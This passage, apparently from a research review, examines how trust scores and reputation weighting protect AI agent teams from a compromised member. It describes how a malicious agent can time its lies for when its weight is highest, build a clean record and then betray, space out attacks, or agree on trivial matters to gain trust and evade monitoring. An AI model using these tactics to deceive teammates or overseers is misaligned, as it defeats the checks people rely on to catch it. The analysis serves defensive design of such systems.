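The guarantee requires penalties that become milder over time. The standard algorithm uses the same penalty throughout, and Bayraktar and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this. Their program combines an honest expert, which is right with probability μ (mu), with a malicious one that knows the correct answer and the honest expert's accuracy. Following the honest expert alone would give an average loss of 1 − μ per round. They prove that a malicious expert that adapts to events can raise the average loss above that level, though not above 1 − μ² in the long run.

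The attack in their proof is simple. Suppose the honest expert is right 70 percent of the time and each error halves an expert's weight:

- **At equal weights, the malicious expert lies.** If the honest expert is right, the program loses 0.5 and the malicious expert's share of the weight drops to one third. If both are wrong, the program loses 1 and the shares stay the same.
- **At a share of one third, it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake.** That mistake costs the program 0.67 and halves the honest expert's weight, which brings the two back to equal weights. The malicious expert then lies again.

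The average loss is 0.335 per round, compared with 0.30 for following the honest expert alone. The malicious expert lies when its weight is high and a lie does the most harm, and tells the truth when its weight is low and the truth helps least. It is right in 70 percent of the rounds, as often as the honest expert, so the two can't be distinguished by counting correct answers.

A harsher penalty helps this attacker. If each error removes 90 percent of an expert's weight instead of half, the same attack raises the average loss to 0.386. The malicious expert loses a larger share of the total weight after a lie, but regains it when the honest expert makes a mistake and receives the same penalty. In DynaTrust, by contrast, a heavy penalty lowers the rate of misconduct that an agent can sustain before the system expels it. The multiplicative weights algorithm never expels an expert.

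The adaptive version of the algorithm avoids these swings. Before each round t, it recalculates every weight from the expert's total number of errors so far:

weight = exp(−η × total errors), with η = √(8 × ln 2 / t)

One more error reduces an expert's weight by 21 percent in round 100, but by only 2.3 percent in round 10,000. By then, a single mistake by the honest expert barely helps the attacker, which has to be right much more often than the honest expert to regain its influence. Because the guarantee applies, no attacker can push the average loss above 1 − μ in the long run, or 0.30 in the example.

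The formula that Bayraktar and colleagues print for the adaptive version applies the milder penalty only to new errors, while old errors keep the harsher penalty from the round in which they happened. The guarantee does not cover that formula. With μ at 0.7, a malicious expert could tell the truth for the first 49 percent of the rounds and lie in the rest, and the program would follow it almost to the end, with an average loss of about 0.51. An operator that softens penalties over time should therefore apply the new rate to the entire record, or early good behaviour will outweigh recent misconduct.

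### Why building trust does not always pay

An attacker does much worse if it has to decide in advance when to lie. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) studied this case with the same two experts and the standard algorithm. They found that always lying is close to the best plan, and that any better plan's advantage per round becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows.

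An expert that always lies soon loses its influence. If each mistake halves an expert's weight, the lies add only about 1.3 to the program's total loss, no matter how long they continue. Over 1,000 rounds with an honest expert that is right 70 percent of the time, the program's total loss is about 301, compared with 300 if it followed the honest expert alone.

Building trust first does no more damage than that. Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth for 700 rounds and lies for the remaining 300. In the first 700 rounds, the program soon puts almost all its weight on the malicious expert and makes hardly any mistakes, while the honest expert makes about 210. This gives the malicious expert a lead just large enough to keep the program relying on it for the last 300 rounds. The program's total loss is again about 300, because the correct answers that built the trust also prevented errors.

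Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, since a naive attacker can do almost as much damage as a sophisticated one. Bayraktar and colleagues take the same result to mean that the malicious expert can't cause extra losses under these conditions. The second reading fits the numbers better, because the honest expert's mistakes cause nearly all of the loss.

An attacker can do slightly more damage by following certain fixed plans than by lying constantly. Etesami and colleagues describe one that resembles an on-off attack. When the honest expert is right 70 percent of the time, the attacker repeats a cycle of three lies and seven truthful answers for the first half of the rounds, then lies until the end. In long simulations, this plan did more damage than constant lying, and an attacker that reacted to events did even more. All of these strategies require the attacker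 to know the correct answers. An attacker with no information about them does best by guessing at random.

These results give every error equal weight, unlike Sobel's. The expert that lies in the last 300 of 1,000 rounds causes no more errors in total than one that always lies, but it chooses when they happen. If the important decisions come at the end, it causes an error in every one of them. The adaptive algorithm has the same weakness, because its guarantee also covers only the total number of errors.

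The guarantee also weakens as the stakes become more unequal, because the extra loss it allows grows in proportion to the largest possible loss in one round. If an ordinary error loses the team 1 unit and the worst possible error loses it 100, the extra loss allowed over 10,000 rounds rises from 118 units to about 11,800. That is more than the team would lose from 10,000 ordinary errors.

### Attacks at random times

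An attacker can also strike at irregular intervals to keep its average behaviour close to normal. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) shows when networks of devices that have to agree on a value, such as robots choosing a direction, can still identify such an attacker. At each step, a malicious device decides at random whether to attack, with a probability that can depend on what it did before.

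For each message, the honest devices receive a "trust observation", a number between 0 and 1 that comes from a source separate from the message's content. For example, a device could examine the direction of a wireless signal to see whether several supposed senders are really one. These observations are noisy, but Akgün and colleagues assume that they are lower on average during an attack than during normal behaviour.

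A fixed cut-off fails against occasional attacks. Suppose observations average 0.8 for normal messages and 0.4 for attacks, and a malicious device attacks 10 percent of the time. Its average is 0.76, well above a cut-off of 0.5. In the method by Akgün and colleagues, a device adds up its observations of each neighbour and compares the totals with the highest one. A neighbour whose total falls too far below the highest loses its influence, and the permitted gap changes over time.

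This works because the difference between the totals grows faster than the noise. If each observation is either 0 or 1, the malicious device in the example is on average 4 points behind an honest one after 100 messages. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 6 points, so the attack can't be distinguished from chance. After 10,000 messages, the device is on average 400 points behind, while chance typically produces a difference of only about 59. Akgün and colleagues prove that the probability of misjudging a neighbour falls almost exponentially with time, and that the honest devices eventually classify all their neighbours correctly.

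The proof depends on two conditions that a careful attacker can violate. First, the attacks must continue at some minimum rate. An agent that attacks once in 10,000 messages has a record too similar to an honest agent's to stand out. Second, the observations must contain information about the attack. A robot can measure a wireless signal that the attacker doesn't fully control, but language-model agents mostly have only one another's text. If a monitor can't distinguish a false "no flaws found" from a true one, the average observation is the same in both cases, and a longer record doesn't help it detect the attack.

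### When a record is worth using

A record is most useful when an agent often makes similar decisions, the team soon learns the results, and no single decision can do great harm. Checking whether code matches its documentation is a good example. The operator collects thousands of comparable results, people find errors when they read the documentation, and a single mistake does little harm. An attacker can gain influence in such work only by doing it well, and if it then lies, it loses that influence before the lies do much harm.

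Slow feedback weakens this protection even if everything else is favourable. If the operator learns the results only after 1,000 reviews, the weights stay the same until then, and a trusted attacker can lie in every review. A good record offers poor protection when an agent approves security changes, because flaws differ from one another, a missed one may stay hidden for years, and one is enough to let an intruder in. For such decisions, the operator has better reason to rely on a second specialist or a limit on the possible damage than on a longer record.

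The two camps therefore disagree more about which decisions and attackers AI teams will face than about the mathematics. The strongest attacks in the theory require an agent that knows the correct answers, tracks its own weight and times its lies accordingly. If the agent knows the weighting rule, it can calculate its weight from the results without seeing its score. Whether language models would carry out such an attack over a long run is an empirical question.

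Experiments with scripted attackers can't settle whether a good record predicts an agent's next action. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* and the DynaTrust tests, the researchers chose when the attacker would strike. That resembles a plan fixed in advance, which is the attacker's weakest position in the theory as long as the weights keep adjusting and every error counts equally. Arghal and colleagues let a model choose its own strategy, but they described a two-round game to it and asked for its reports in the first round, so it had no long history to learn from.

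A more informative experiment would run a team through several thousand decisions of unequal importance. One agent would have a harmful goal and would learn the result of each decision, but nobody would tell it when to attack. The researchers could reveal the scoring rule in some runs and hide it in others, and compare fixed penalties, fading trust and the adaptive algorithm. They would need to measure both the number of errors and the harm from each. Lying at a steady rate would show up in the agent's record, but if the agent learned to lie when its weight was high or the decision was important, a good record would offer little protection against its next action.

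## Whether language models use trust information in proportion

Even an accurate trust score helps a team only if the team gives it the right weight. Suppose a reviewer is 70 percent sure that a change is unsafe, and another agent, which is right 65 percent of the time, reports that the change is safe. If the two judge independently, the log-odds rule lowers the reviewer's confidence to 56 percent, so the reviewer should still call the change unsafe. A program does this calculation exactly, but a language model that reads "trust 0.65" in its prompt might approximate it, ignore the number, or defer completely to the other agent.

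An operator can show trust scores to the agents or keep them in a program that weights the agents' answers. Showing them also works for negotiations and written reports, where there are no votes to count. But if models overreact to the scores, a specialist with an inflated score gets even more influence than the program would give it, and if they ignore the scores, measuring reliability has no effect.

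### A stated record in a simple task

The best evidence that a model can respond in proportion comes from Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna six invented records on a question such as which of two canal locks opened first. The prompt then gave an analyst's conclusion and how many of the last 20 such questions the analyst had answered correctly, which ranged from 0 to 20. The researchers added further records until the model changed its answer. They compared the number needed with and without the analyst's statement to work out how many records had the same effect as the statement.

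The weight the model gave to the analyst had a correlation of 0.99 with the stated results. In 94.7 percent of 550 measurements, the model's opinion moved in the direction the theory predicted, which is away from the analyst's conclusion when the analyst is mostly wrong. But the correlation doesn't show that the weights were the right size, because it would be the same if the model gave every analyst twice the proper weight. The experiment also covered only one model, and nobody was trying to mislead it.

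The same model was less careful when it had to judge an agent's reliability for itself. In a second experiment, Caticha and colleagues asked the model how sound another agent's judgment was, before and after that agent commented on a topic such as whether education needs to be difficult. The model's trust mostly rose when the agent agreed with it and fell when the agent disagreed, although these topics have no correct answer. A compromised agent might therefore gain trust by agreeing with its teammates on matters the attacker doesn't care about. This is a reason to prefer trust scores that the operator measures over scores that the agents form themselves.

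### When agents stop checking a reliable partner

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by whether an agent pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents play a series of escape games. Each agent solves an arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits all four answers as a password. An agent can see who supports an answer to another puzzle but not the answer itself, though it can spend a coin to solve that puzzle independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

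Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose errors Chen controlled. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with the same model without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a partner that is always right | With a partner that failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
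| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models reduced their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4 mini made 0.8 fewer checks per game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. These totals include checks of every teammate, so they measure trust in the whole team.

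A compromised partner benefits when the others stop checking its work. Only about one in seven of GPT-5.1's few remaining checks were on the scripted partner, or one every 17 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro never checked that partner. Checking less was a reasonable response to a perfect record, but an attacker could build such a record and then exploit the lack of checks.

In the game, a wrong answer soon has visible consequences, unlike a missed security flaw. Suppose the software team's coordinator checked the security specialist as rarely as GPT-5.1 checked its partner, and a check always exposed a false report. A specialist that lied in every review would get about 16 false reports through before the first check. If it lied only about the five flaws that matter to the attacker, the coordinator would have a 27 percent chance of checking at least one of those reports.

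The models became more suspicious after failures, but not always of the agent that had failed. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed almost half of its checks at the partner that had failed. Opus and Sonnet aimed only about a quarter at it and kept checking teammates that had never made a mistake. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus and Sonnet increased their checks. But the partner's earlier good record still reduced their checking, to about half as many checks on average as they made without any memory.

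Trust also returned more slowly after a failure than it first formed. Models came to trust a partner with a clean record within a few games. When an 11-game series began with a failure, most models had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the end.

The timing of failures affected how the models checked their partners. Sonnet later aimed 57 percent of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 percent at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. A Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would end at almost the same value in both cases, 0.80 for the adjacent failures and 0.79 for the separate ones. An agent might therefore gain more from spacing out its attacks when a language model judges its record than when a formula does.

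Distrust also did harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted a password about half as often as GPT-5.1, and its agents survived only 44 percent of the time in games with partner failures, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1. In 99 percent of these deaths, the cause was that nobody had submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. But the game was designed to punish delay, and Flash may have done badly for other reasons. Chen's objection also applies less to automatic permission checks, which take less than a millisecond.

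The experiment used only five runs per model with the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. The partner's errors also followed a script, so it never took advantage of the others' reduced checking.

### Finding the saboteur without benefiting from it

An agent that knows whom to distrust can still use that knowledge poorly. In the negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues, five parties, one of them a saboteur, had to agree on a project's budget, location and three other issues. A deal needed four votes, so the four honest parties could pass one without the saboteur. Every game had at least seven deals that all four could accept. Some honest parties were "hard bargainers", which held out for more than their minimum.

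The agents rated one another after each of 20 games. The researchers tried the Beta scores described earlier, a fixed list of five signs of obstruction, and the agents' own criteria. By the fifth game, agents in teams with two hard bargainers trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at identifying the saboteur when it used its own criteria, while Grok-4.1-Fast did best with the fixed list.

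Some agents then saw only the scores, while others also received instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal, with ranges covering the three rating methods.

| Model and number of hard bargainers | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 46.5% |
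| Grok-4.1-Fast, one | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 33.5% |

Scores alone never produced a statistically significant increase in agreements. With both scores and instructions, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than without scores, but the instructions made no significant difference to Gemini. Some of Grok's gain may have come from the instructions alone, because with one hard bargainer its agreement rate rose by 10 points even when the scores were random, though that increase could be due to chance.

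The researchers gave instructed Grok agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed, to test whether the improvement came from better scores or better use of them. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the uninstructed agents had useful information that they did not act on. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

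In most failed Gemini games with trust scores, an honest party proposed a deal that met every honest party's minimum, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur, but in only 0.8 percent of cases did it reason that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. An agent that knows a colleague is unreliable also has to work out what that implies for its own decision.

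A program could have acted on the scores directly. If it had excluded the saboteur's vote and still allowed one rejection, these near misses would have passed. But the program would also have overruled an honest party that wanted a better deal, which is harder to justify in a negotiation than in a vote about facts. Sarker and colleagues did not test such a rule.

### Training models to learn from their peers' records

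*Epistemic Context Learning* attempts to teach models to use their peers' track records. The researchers first tested two small models that they had trained to answer questions with help from two peers, one that had always been right in the past and one that had always been wrong. When the researchers swapped the peers, so that the reliable one was now wrong, the models' accuracy generally changed little, which showed that the models had hardly used the history.

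The models did rely heavily on their peers' current answers. When both peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 73.0 to 5.4 percent. It reached 64.9 percent when the researchers trained and tested it without peers, so it must have followed its peers on many questions it could have answered alone.

The method in *Epistemic Context Learning* therefore splits the task into two stages:

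1. The model sees only the past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. In one version, it must name the most trustworthy peer.
2. The model sees this summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, and then gives its own answer.

For smaller models, the researchers added training that rewards choosing the correct peer in the first stage and giving the correct answer in the second. They tested the method with one peer that was always right and three that argued for wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 78.9 to 90.0 percent for a trained Qwen3-4B, and from 87.8 to 98.9 percent for Gemini 3 Flash without extra training. On the harder GPQA questions, a trained Qwen3-8B improved only from 50.0 to 52.5 percent, a difference of one question on a 40-question test.

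The researchers then made the trusted peer give a wrong answer and a previously unreliable peer give the right one. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the models saw their peers' answers without the reasoning and summarised the history in their own words.

| Model | No history | Trusted peer is right | Trusted peer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
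| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

The history raised Gemini's accuracy by 12 points when the trusted peer was right and lowered it by 38 when that peer was wrong. Using the history therefore raises average accuracy if the trusted peer is wrong on fewer than about a quarter of the questions. But this average gives every question equal weight, regardless of how much is at stake.

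GPT-5-mini was much harder to mislead. The researchers suggest it weighed the trusted peer's record against its own ability to check the answer. It also gained only about one point from the history when the peer was right. The form of the summary affected the other models, but not consistently. When Gemini had to name the best peer instead of describing them all, its accuracy after the betrayal was higher on MMLU-Pro (66.7 percent) but lower on GPQA (35 percent, compared with 50).

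These experiments don't show whether a model can learn to give a moderately reliable peer moderate influence. When one peer is always right and the others always wrong, the best response is to follow that peer completely. The extra reward also depends only on choosing the right peer, not on how much more reliable that peer is. *Epistemic Context Learning* warns that models may rely too much on a peer that an attacker later compromises.

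### Teams that give an expert too little weight

Too little deference wastes the specialist's knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four models that discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On five sets of exam-style questions, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 percent below their best member. These losses are relative, so if the best member is right 80 percent of the time, a team with a 10 percent loss is right 72 percent of the time.

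The teams underused the expert even when they were told who it was. In one task, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one agent had the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. Identifying this expert to the team improved results only modestly, even though the researchers had refined the prompts to encourage deference. The other agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and their own. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and larger teams diluted the expert's knowledge further.

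In the software team, the generalists could resist a security specialist's warning about a serious flaw in the same way. If they treat it as one opinion to balance against four others, they may settle on a milder warning that does not block the change.

Pappu and colleagues also found that agents' tendency to compromise protected their teams from sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to undermine its team, performance fell only slightly. But they ran this test without an expert, so the saboteur had no special standing. The result doesn't show that compromise would protect a team from an attacker with an inflated reputation. In the medical experiment described earlier, agents switched to a senior clinician's bad advice in every run once they had read that he was highly experienced.

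The final vote also gave all four agents equal influence, so the expert's knowledge counted only as far as it changed the others' votes. A program that gave the expert's vote more weight might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without changing the models' discussion.

### Why the operator cannot just ask

Asking agents how much they trust one another may be a poor way to detect excessive deference. The evidence comes from *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all older models. The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust between two agents, such as small talk or a prompt describing a long collaboration, and compared their effects on the questionnaire, the investment games and the persuasion tests.

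Approaches that raised trust on the questionnaire often did not change behaviour. Correlations between the questionnaire's three scales and the behavioural measures ranged from −0.54 to 0.13.

The persuasion test also shows that influence can grow without any evidence of reliability. One agent tried to change another's answer to a yes-or-no question, using the same argument each time. A short friendly conversation beforehand raised its success rate by 15 to 18 percentage points, averaged over the three models. A formula based on past accuracy would have given that conversation no weight, so *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* supports keeping at least the final weighting outside the agents.

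### Showing scores or applying them by formula

The main argument for applying trust weights outside the model is that the operator knows what they will do. A program treats a score of 0.65 the same way whichever model the agents run on, and it can enforce a ceiling. When the agents are shown the scores instead, the effect depends on the model and the instructions. For example, GPT-OSS-120B was very easy to mislead when a prompt told agents to follow their highest-ranked colleagues.

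However, a program can weight only outputs that it can combine numerically, such as votes or probabilities, and it can't tell a coordinator how to interpret a long report. It also has to collect the votes before the agents influence one another. If a compromised specialist has already persuaded two generalists, the program counts their votes as independent support for the wrong answer. But if the program collects votes before any discussion, they will include errors that discussion would have corrected.

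The reason to teach models to weigh their peers' answers, instead of using a formula, is that trust scores can be wrong. A formula follows an inflated score exactly, while a model may detect that a trusted peer's answer makes no sense, as GPT-5-mini apparently did. To do this, the model must be able to check the answer, and the generalists in the software team cannot check answers to security questions.

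On this evidence, a program should apply the weights wherever a decision is made by vote, and operators should test each model before showing it trust scores for any other purpose. This recommendation could change if training produced models that respond to small differences in reliability and still resist a trusted peer's errors.

For a direct comparison, researchers would give teams the same questions and peer messages under four conditions: no scores, displayed scores, weights that a program applies to the first answers, and a model trained to weigh its peers. The peers should be right 55, 65, 80 or 95 percent of the time, because tests with only perfect and useless peers can't show whether teams trust peers in proportion to their reliability. In some runs, the researchers would inflate one score by a known amount or have a reliable peer deliberately mislead the team on the most important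 questions.

The researchers would compare how far each message moved an agent's stated probability with the shift that the log-odds rule prescribes. They would also record final accuracy and the harm from targeted errors. If the trained models matched the rule when scores were accurate and did less harm than the rule when scores were inflated, operators would have good reason to let models weigh the messages. If the rule did better in both cases, showing scores to the agents would add risk without improving decisions.
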